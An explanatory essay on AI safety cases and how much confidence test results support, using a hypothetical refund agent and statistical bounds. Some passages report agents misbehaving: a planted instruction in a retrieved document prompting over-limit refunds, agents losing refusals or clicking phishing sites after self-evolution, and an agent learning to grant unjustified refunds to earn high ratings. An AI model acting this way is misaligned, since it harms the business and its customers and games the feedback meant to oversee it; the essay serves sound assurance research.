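# Stating calibrated confidence in safety claims about AI systems that change after testing

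## What does a safety claim about an AI system say, and what can change after the tests?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for such an argument about any property, such as security or reliability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. They have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. In energy and transport, they replaced fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics blamed those rules for letting firms comply without thinking through the dangers of their own systems. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

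AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases around 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows its definition from the Ministry of Defence, which asks for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's example, a system fails if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The arguments and the evidence support the conclusion that the system meets the objectives. The scope lists the conditions under which that conclusion holds.

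### One claim, taken apart

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a single conclusion: "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." This is the top-level claim, which the rest of the case is meant to support. A claim is a statement about the world that may be true or false. This one is too broad to test directly, so they split it into two sub-claims. The first is that the system, even with its safeguards removed, would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

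An argument here is the step that connects a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it. Splitting a claim into parts works only if the parts cover the whole, which is easy in this case because "novel" just means "not conventional". The steps further down are harder. Goemans and colleagues narrow the conventional sub-claim to particular dangers, for instance that the system might help a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test that on real infrastructure, so they substitute a claim about practice exercises in which the solver searches a purpose-built system for a hidden string of characters. The exercise scores and the records of how the testers ran the exercises are both evidence. The substitution is sound only if failing the exercises is a good sign that the system would also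 fail to help with a real attack.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give a simple one for a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". The cyber case has its own. For novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the case when new dangers appear, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer cannot remove such a defeater and knowingly accepts it, it becomes a residual doubt. (How several doubts combine into one level of confidence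 is a problem of its own.)

Feakins and colleagues object that the novel-attack branch gives no argument connecting its claim to its evidence. They have a point, because the sub-claim is that there is no risk of a novel attack, while the evidence, monitoring and an emergency plan, concerns what the developer will do once one appears. The purpose of a safety case is to supply the missing argument, which here would explain why those measures are enough to support the sub-claim.

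### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop builds a customer-service agent. A language model reads each customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to issue a refund through a payment tool. The agent keeps notes on past conversations, and a separate program blocks any refund above a fixed limit. The shop counts an action as harmful if it refunds somebody who is not entitled to a refund, refunds more than the limit, or discloses one customer's details to another. Before release, staff sample 3,000 tasks from the shop's records of customer requests, run the agent on each and find no harmful action. The shop releases the agent, and its manager tells the board that the agent is safe.

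The shop has tested what *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calls a "configured system", which is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, safeguards and setting of use. The paper illustrates the difference from a model alone with a refund agent. In 3 of 20 trials, an instruction planted in a document that the agent retrieves leads the model to attempt a refund above the limit. The operator then adds a check on the server, outside the model's reach. When reviewers force 60 over-limit attempts, none goes through. The model has not improved, and a planted instruction can still lead it to attempt the refund. Srivastava invented these numbers, so they are not evidence about real agents.

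In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that feeds a model its inputs and passes on its answers. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the replies, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

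Part of this may come from the measurement rather than the models' behavior, because the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question. This explanation hardly helps anyone who wants to apply the bare model's score to the product. The effects run in opposite directions, so no standard correction applies, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

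A usable safety claim has to specify what it covers, which "the agent is safe" does not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a work on robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, the authority the system has and the criteria for acceptable risk.

### What can change after release

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume that the product is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable and that people manage changes. A deployed agent can break all three assumptions. According to *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026), an agent's dependencies include its models, prompts, tools, retrieval sources, files, permissions and schedules, as well as whoever uses its output downstream.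 For the refund agent, six kinds of change matter most.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and any further training changes them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined a computer-operating agent before and after it trained itself on tasks chosen based on its own failures. After the retraining, the agent clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before. A shop that rents its model can also end up with different weights without doing anything, if the supplier replaces the version it serves.

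Prompts, tools and the order in which an agent uses them can change while the weights stay the same. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that can identify a patient. In another experiment, the share of harmful coding requests that an agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent after an automatic optimiser rearranged the agent's steps to improve its programming.

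Memory is whatever an agent stores from earlier tasks and consults in later ones. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a model whose weights never changed, and asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The cause was visible in the logs. At some point after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A test that stopped at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar but steeper drift in *MemEvoBench*, where they planted misleading entries in agents' memories and had simulated users reward risky shortcuts. On 83 workflow tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely 73.5 percent of the time in the first round and 94 percent in the third.

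Safeguards change too, often as a side effect of ordinary software maintenance. In Srivastava's example, the server-side check stops a manipulated model from issuing refunds. If a later release of the payment software weakened that check, the model would still attempt the same refunds, and the failure of all 60 forced attempts in testing would no longer be a reason to expect new attempts to fail.

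Users and attackers adapt to what works. The food-delivery company Zomato noticed a spike in complaints about smashed cakes and found that customers were sending photographs edited with AI, according to Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers*. Modern Retail reports a similar case at the American bedding company Boll & Branch, where a shopper submitted pictures of a torn set of sheets and one picture still carried an AI watermark. Tasks that the refund agent's testers had sampled from last year's records would contain few or no such pictures.

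Finally, the world around the system can change while the system itself stays the same. Suppose banks begin to settle refunds within seconds instead of two days. The agent makes the same rare mistakes as before, but staff who used to cancel them the next morning now find the money gone. Outside changes can also undermine the cyber case, and Goemans and colleagues require a procedure for revising it when external threats change.

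One of these changes can also cause another. For example, a customer might use a faked photograph to get a refund and then leave a five-star rating. The agent stores the episode as a success, so a change in the users has caused a change in the agent's memory.

### Three things the claim may be about

When the manager tells the board that the agent is safe, she may mean any of three things, and the 3,000 clean tasks support each one to a different degree.

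She may mean the exact configuration that her staff tested: this model version, this prompt, these tools and limits, and the memory as it was that week. The test is then direct evidence about the claim, because it sampled the agent's behaviour on the shop's usual kind of task. The remaining questions are whether the sample was large enough and whether it resembled real use.

The board probably understands the claim more broadly, to mean that the service will be safe over the coming year. That claim covers configurations that do not exist yet, customers who have not yet written in, and far more tasks than the test did. If the agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, it would pass a 3,000-task test about three times in four, but it would take about 100 harmful actions in a year of a million tasks, even if nothing about it changed. The test supports a statement about the service on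 its first day. The rest of the support for the year-long claim has to come from reasons to think that later changes will be harmless or that somebody will catch the harmful ones.

Some safety cases explicitly cover a future period. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Their top-level claim covers the agent and its updates for three months. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has no fixed end date. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a limited amount of additional training, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

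The manager may instead be claiming that any version of an agent that passes her company's checks will be safe enough, which is a claim about how the company makes and updates its agents. The clean test is only one observation for that claim, because it covers one version. A careless company with a lucky first product would have the same result. Evidence about a process comes from many versions, and it can point the opposite way from evidence about a product. If the test had found a harmful refund and the shop had held back the release, that would have been evidence against the configuration but fairly good evidence for the process.

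Researchers disagree somewhat about whether process belongs in a safety case at all. Buhl and colleagues insist that the conclusion must be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough, rather than about having tested it with the best available techniques. They also distinguish a safety case, which covers one system, from a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for all its systems. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers rely too heavily on testing the finished product. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. The two positions are largely compatible. A developer that has followed its procedure can't offer that fact alone as a safety claim, but it can claim that the versions the procedure lets through are safe enough if it has separate evidence for this.

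The cyber claim mixes the three. Its conventional branch depends on tests of a particular system, while its novel-attack branch depends on what the developer will notice and do in the months after release. Accepting the test results in full would therefore settle only the conventional branch.

### How sure is the person making the claim?

All of these claims have a yes-or-no form. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that this leaves a decision-maker asking how much confidence to place in the "yes". Confidence here means the probability that someone assigns to the claim being true, given the evidence. They compare the developer to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often she is right. For example, of the days on which she is 95 percent confident of sunshine, about 19 in 20 are sunny. Similarly,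 a developer who attaches 95 percent confidence to safety claims is calibrated if about 19 in 20 of those claims prove true.

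## How does confidence in a claim differ from uncertainty about the system?

Suppose the shop's manager knew that exactly one in 10,000 was her refund agent's rate of harmful actions per task on typical customer requests. She still couldn't say whether the next request would go wrong. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when the failure rate is known. In practice, nobody knows the rate. It might be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 or zero, and 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action don't settle which. Her uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it.

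Software failures involve chance, or aleatory uncertainty, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when users will send them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) notes that some software experts used to deny that programs had any such uncertainty, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever they recur exactly. A language model adds more chance, since it usually picks its words partly at random.

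Epistemic uncertainty has more varied sources. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) traces it to training data that may not represent real conditions, surroundings that nobody can fully specify, and the unpredictable way a trained network handles unfamiliar inputs. The shop's manager also has more ordinary doubts, such as whether her staff recognised every harmful action when they checked the 3,000 tasks. More testing and better checking would reduce such doubts but would not make harmful actions rarer. To do that, the shop has to change the agent or the way people use it.

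### A probability about a probability

The manager now tells the board, "The failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and I am 99 percent confident." Her clean test alone would not justify this confidence, so suppose she has other evidence. The 1 in 10,000 limit is a claim about the agent, and it is true or false whatever anyone believes. Her 99 percent confidence depends on her evidence, so a colleague who has seen different evidence might be 80 percent confident in the same claim without either of them having made a mistake.

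A board member will probably remember the 1 in 10,000 and take the 99 percent as reassurance. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show why that is wrong. What the board needs is the chance that the next task ends in harm. If the claim is true, which has probability 0.99, that chance is at most 0.0001. If the claim is false, the manager has said nothing about how bad the agent is, so for all the board knows it fails every time. The chance of harm is therefore at most

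0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010099,

or about 1 in 100. This is a hundred times worse than the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would hardly change the result.

In general, if the claimed rate is *y* and the doubt is *x*, the bound is *x* + *y* − *xy*, so doubt raises the bound exactly as much as an equal failure rate does. Someone who wants to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, based on a claim of 1 in 10,000, needs 99.91 percent confidence in that claim. To treat 1 in 100,000 as safe, she needs more than 99.999 percent confidence in a claimed rate below 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

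The worst case is very harsh, because an agent that failed every time would have failed the first test. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly clean tests lower the bound on the chance of failure for an expert who starts out 99 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The bound is about 1 in 95 before any testing and about 1 in 1,700 after 50 clean tests. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the checkers catch every failure, but the remaining 1 percent of doubt is often about those assumptions. If the shop's staff can't spot a doctored photograph, thousands of clean results provide little evidence about refunds for doctored photographs.

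The manager could also argue that the agent's failure rate would be limited even if her claim were false. If she can show that it would be at most 1 in 100, the bound improves to about 1 in 5,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention limits of this kind, but warn that they are harder to defend than assuming the worst case.

Doubt also raises the assessed chance of failure under less extreme assumptions, because the true failure rate can't be below zero but can be much higher than expected. In one model from Bloomfield and colleagues, an assessor thinks the most likely rate is 3 in 1,000, but is only 67 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. Averaged over all the rates the assessor considers possible, the chance of failure on the next demand is 1 in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very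 high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100, yet the average rate implied by their beliefs was about 1 in 100.

### Does the weather forecaster help?

Barrett and colleagues use their weather forecaster example to separate the two probabilities. Her forecast is the claim, and they treat her 95 percent as a property of the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast. For AI, the belief that a deployed system will be safe depends on both the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it. Barrett and colleagues don't say how to combine the two. One way is the calculation for the refund agent, which multiplies them and adds the chance that the argument is wrong but the system is safe anyway. The worst case assumes that this added chance is zero.

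The analogy correctly separates a forecast from the forecaster's reliability, but it fits less well in other respects. Everyone can see by evening whether the day was sunny, whereas a false claim about a failure rate can look true for a long time, because rare failures seldom show up in a few thousand tasks. A closer analogy would be a forecaster who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 10 percent and is 95 percent sure that this figure is about right. She would learn almost nothing about either number from one dry day.

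She also has a record of hundreds of similar days, and Barrett and colleagues explicitly assume that her past record is a guide to her future one. A developer may have only a handful of safety cases, each for a different system.

The meaning of the 95 percent is also ambiguous. Barrett and colleagues sometimes describe confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, which is not quite the probability that the claim is true. If the shop lost its test records, the argument that the agent is safe would fail, but the agent would be as safe as before. Since a claim can be true even when the argument for it is bad, confidence in the argument is at best a lower limit on confidence in the claim.

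### Strong claims held weakly, weak claims held strongly

A developer can choose which claim to make. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The same evidence will usually justify less confidence in the first claim than in the second.

The refund agent shows how steep the trade can be. Suppose that the manager began by regarding every possible failure rate as equally likely, and that her 3,000 clean tasks were representative and correctly checked. Her confidence then depends on what she chooses to claim:

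| Claim about the failure rate | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| At most 1 in 500 | 99.8% |

All three rows describe the same state of belief, so the chance that the next task ends in harm is about 1 in 3,000 whichever one she reports to the board. Choosing a weaker claim makes her statement more likely to be true but doesn't reduce the risk to customers.

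Making a weaker claim can still be right if somebody checks that it is good enough. Bishop and colleagues describe how this happened with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. In the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it. Even so, Bishop and colleagues complain that it was unclear how confident anyone had been in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

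### Confidence levels and the weight of evidence

The confidence level of a statistical test describes the test procedure, which is different from confidence in a claim. Suppose a regulator passes any agent that completes 4,602 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 1 percent chance of passing, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. The procedure therefore has a confidence level of 99 percent for the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

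The claim may still be much less than 99 percent likely to be true of an agent that has passed. If 1,000 agents are tested, of which 990 fail once in 1,000 tasks and 10 never fail, about ten of the bad agents will pass by luck, along with all ten good ones. Anyone who knows this should be about 50 percent confident in an agent that has passed. Bishop and colleagues use the same figure of 4,602 tests but read the 99 percent as the probability that the claim is true, which requires an assumption about what the assessor believed beforehand. If she regarded all failure rates as equally likely, the confidence level and the probability that the claim is true are almost the same.

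The weight of evidence behind a probability is different again. For example, two coins come from a box in which some of the coins are bent. One has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the other has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability for the well-tested coin rises only to 50.5 percent, because ten tosses add little to the evidence from the first 1,000. For the untested coin, it rises to about 92 percent, if every degree of bending was equally likely to begin with.

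Before the extra tosses, somebody could be 99.8 percent confident that the well-tested coin's chance of heads was between 45 and 55 percent, but only 10 percent confident of the same claim about the untested coin. A lot of evidence doesn't always mean high confidence, though, because it may count against the claim. After the 1,000 tosses of the well-tested coin, for example, somebody would have almost no confidence that its chance of heads was more than 60 percent.

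Safety engineers also use "weight" for the force of a single piece of evidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) measure it by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In their example, engineers thoroughly checked a tool for judging test results on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The old checks would have come out the same whether or not the tool can judge the changed requirements, so they have zero weight as evidence that it can. Barrett and colleagues add that a claim can be highly probable after the evidence comes in simply because it was highly probable before.

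### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts word it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors separate terms for how likely an outcome is and how confident they are in a finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) attaches percentages to the likelihood terms. For example, "very likely" means 90 to 100 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1 percent. Confidence has five grades, from "very low" to "very high", with no percentages attached. Authors choose a grade by judging how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. If they state a likelihood without a confidence grade, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

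Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence grades as probabilities. "Confidence" in this scheme is therefore closer to the weight of evidence than to the probability that a finding is true. The IPCC previously used the word to mean the correctness of the underlying data, models or analyses, according to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). That earlier meaning resembles confidence in an argument.

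Under the rules, "about as likely as not" means a probability of 33 to 66 percent, and authors must not use it to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase would suit the coin tossed 1,000 times. For the untested coin, an author would have to report that the evidence is limited.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that American intelligence agencies follow. It sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). An analyst's confidence is separate from likelihood and may depend on the logic of the assessment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence rating and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also asks them, where appropriate, to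 name signs that would change how uncertain they are. The shop's manager could do the same by telling the board that a rise in doctored photographs would make her less sure of her claim.

The separation has not worked very well in practice. A paper written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024) describes probability and confidence as "separate but not separable". For example, an analyst can plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because near certainty requires good evidence. Agencies disagreed about what the confidence ratings meant, senior readers were confused, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper considers dropping the ratings. Climate scientists have had similar trouble. *Confident, likely,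 or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

Verbal probability scales also don't distinguish among the very low probabilities that matter in AI safety. An IPCC author could call both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance "exceptionally unlikely", and the lowest band in ICD 203 goes no lower than 1 percent. A developer who calls a risk "very low" is similarly imprecise. Numbers would be more precise, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer them where there is enough information, but safety engineers are wary of them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, and only one had a positive view.

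### Is one number enough?

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them as evidence comes in, might object that a separate statement of confidence is unnecessary. She can average over every failure rate she considers possible, as Bloomfield and colleagues do, and arrive at one chance of harm on the next task. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) similarly argues that the people who use intelligence estimates need a single usable probability. In Jackisch's method, confidence determines how far an analyst may depart from the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases, and the reader gets one figure.

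The objection is correct for a decision about a single task, but not for one about many tasks. Suppose one agent is known to fail once in 10,000 tasks. Another comes from a supplier 99 percent of whose products never fail, while the other 1 percent have a fault that makes them fail once in 100 tasks. The chance of harm on the next task is 1 in 10,000 for both agents. Over a year of a million tasks, the first agent will cause about 100 harmful actions. The second will most likely cause none, but there is a 1 percent chance that it will cause about 10,000. Bishop and colleagues warn more generally that a cautious figure for the next demand can't simply be multiplied out to give the chance of surviving many demands.

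The two agents also call for different decisions about testing. Another 500 tests would be a waste of money for the agent whose rate is already known. If the other agent has the fault, the same 500 tests would expose it more than 99 times in 100. If that agent passed them all, the probability that it has the fault would drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15,000. Someone given only the figure of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether an agent was worth testing further.

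A Bayesian's beliefs about the possible failure rates already include this, but she needs the whole distribution of those beliefs, not just its average. A claim with a confidence attached is a crude way to tell someone else part of that distribution.

Testing of this kind improves the decision without changing the agent. British safety regulation already had the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a companion principle requiring developers to be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had achieved the claimed level of safety. Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had formally adopted the idea, although Britain's nuclear safety principles by then required independent "confidence-building" checks.

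## How much confidence can test results support?

If the refund agent's failure rate is *p*, it completes one task without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks would have less than one chance in a trillion of completing 3,000 tasks without harm, while one that fails once in 10,000 would usually do so. The chance is 1 in 20 when (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives a failure rate of 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000.

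The clean test therefore rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 at the 95 percent confidence level. To rule out rates above some other value *p*, the shop needs enough tasks, *n*, to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* below 0.05. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* tasks (the rule of three). The last column below assumes that each task takes one staff member two minutes to check.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Checking time |
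| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 100,000 hours |

A shop that handles a million tasks a year and wants to rule out an average of more than one harmful action a year would have to test three years' worth of tasks. These numbers also assume that no test task ends in harm. If one of the 3,000 tasks had ended in harm, the test would rule out only rates above about 1 in 630. The shop would then need about 4,700 tasks in all, with no second failure, to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

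### Very low failure rates

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements far stricter than those at the bottom of this table. The best known is that a civil airliner should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that counts only one of the many systems on board.

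Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini show that after any period of failure-free operation, she should give the system a 50% chance of lasting for another period of the same length. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, for example, she should give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also have none. To have the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours, she would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

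An assessor who is already confident in a system needs less testing, but most of her final confidence will then predate the test. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the assessor must have thought before the test that it had a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised her estimate by only four percentage points.

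Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, testers had run it for 22 times as long as its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. (Whether a fix creates a new fault is a separate worry.)

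They conclude that better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence. Standards writers seem to agree. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a system at once, so they may be able to afford a few million test tasks. But a person or another system still has to judge the results, and a million tasks written by the same generator may not include the unusual requests that real customers will send.

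The more practical response is to require less of the software, as happened at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that barred a plant's safety analysis from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the shop, the extra protection might be a person who approves every large refund.

### What the assessor already believed

The shop's manager probably has some reason to trust her agent besides the test. Bayesian statistics can combine that reason with the test results, but it requires a prior, a full description of how likely she thought each possible failure rate was before the test. She is unlikely to have one. The previous calculation for her 3,000 tasks treated all failure rates as equally likely. That assumption is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies she was 90 percent sure before the test that the agent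 would fail more than one task in ten, and nobody who believed that would release it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient prior adds assumptions that the assessor never meant to make. This may do little harm when many failures have been recorded, because the data outweigh the prior, but with few or none the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes only the part of the assessor's prior belief that she can justify and uses the worst case for the rest.

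Suppose the manager can justify being 90 percent confident, before the test, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She has no view on how the 90 percent is spread over the rates up to that figure or how the other 10 percent is spread above it. She wants to make the weaker claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit her partial belief, and the method is to find the one that leaves her least confident in the claim after a test with no failures.

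For the 90 percent, the least favourable choice is to give the good agent the highest failure rate her belief allows, exactly 1 in 10,000. An agent that never failed would be certain to pass, so a clean result would count strongly in its favour.

The worst place to put the 10 percent is just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the agent has the best chance of passing the test. Putting it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would be too optimistic because the claim would still be true. Putting it at 1 in 10 would also be too optimistic because the test would almost certainly expose such an agent.

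This leaves only two possible agents. The good one passes 3,000 tasks with probability 0.9999^3000 = 0.741, and the bad one with probability 0.999^3000 = 0.0497. By Bayes' theorem, the manager's confidence after a clean test is at least

(0.9 × 0.741) / (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.0497) = 0.993.

In general, if her prior confidence is *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, and she wants to claim that it is at most some larger rate *p*, then *n* clean tasks give her a confidence of at least

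*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

A clean test of 3,000 tasks multiplies the odds on the good agent by about 15, whatever they were before. How much good that does depends on where she started:

| Prior confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" | Least confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000" after 3,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
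| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driverless cars. In their example, the claim is that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, and the prior belief is that they are a hundred times safer. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the zero-failure calculation and found that the claim requires 275 million miles without a death at a 95 percent confidence level. An assessor with 90 percent confidence in the prior belief needs 69 million miles to be 95 percent confident in the claim, and one with 10 percent confidence in it needs 476 million. The formula above reproduces both figures. Assuming the worst can require less testing than the classical method because the classical method makes no allowance for a good design.

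Suppose the manager wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the figure in her prior belief. The good agent's failure rate can be just below that figure and the bad one's just above it, so no test can tell them apart. Her guaranteed confidence therefore stays at 90 percent, whether the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure or 3 million. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing will support a claim of any lower rate unless she can justify a further prior belief.

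A lot therefore depends on the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on the record of similar systems, and above all on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can check by conventional means. The shop's server-side limit is one such mechanism. It supports high confidence that the agent won't issue a refund above the limit, but it doesn't prevent small refunds to people who aren't entitled to them.

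The record of similar systems adds only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To be 90 percent confident that a new agent meets the 1 in 10,000 target, the shop would need eight earlier agents, all known to have met it, and would have to assume that the new one is like them.

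The worst case depends on the question. Suppose the manager, with the same 90 percent prior belief and the same clean test, asks how likely it is that the next 3,000 tasks will all be clean. The bad agent that lowers this probability most fails about once in 2,900 tasks, rather than once in 1,000, and the guaranteed probability is 72 percent. Reusing the earlier pair of agents would give a slightly too optimistic 74 percent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for questions of this form and note more generally that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

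### Unrepresentative tasks and missed failures

All these calculations assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of real use. Suppose doctored photographs appear in 1 percent of real refund requests and in none of the 3,000 test tasks. The clean test then limits the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 on the other 99 percent of requests, but sets no limit for requests with doctored photographs. If the agent accepted every doctored photograph, it could fail on up to about 1 task in 90 overall, and another 30,000 test tasks from the same old records would not reveal this.

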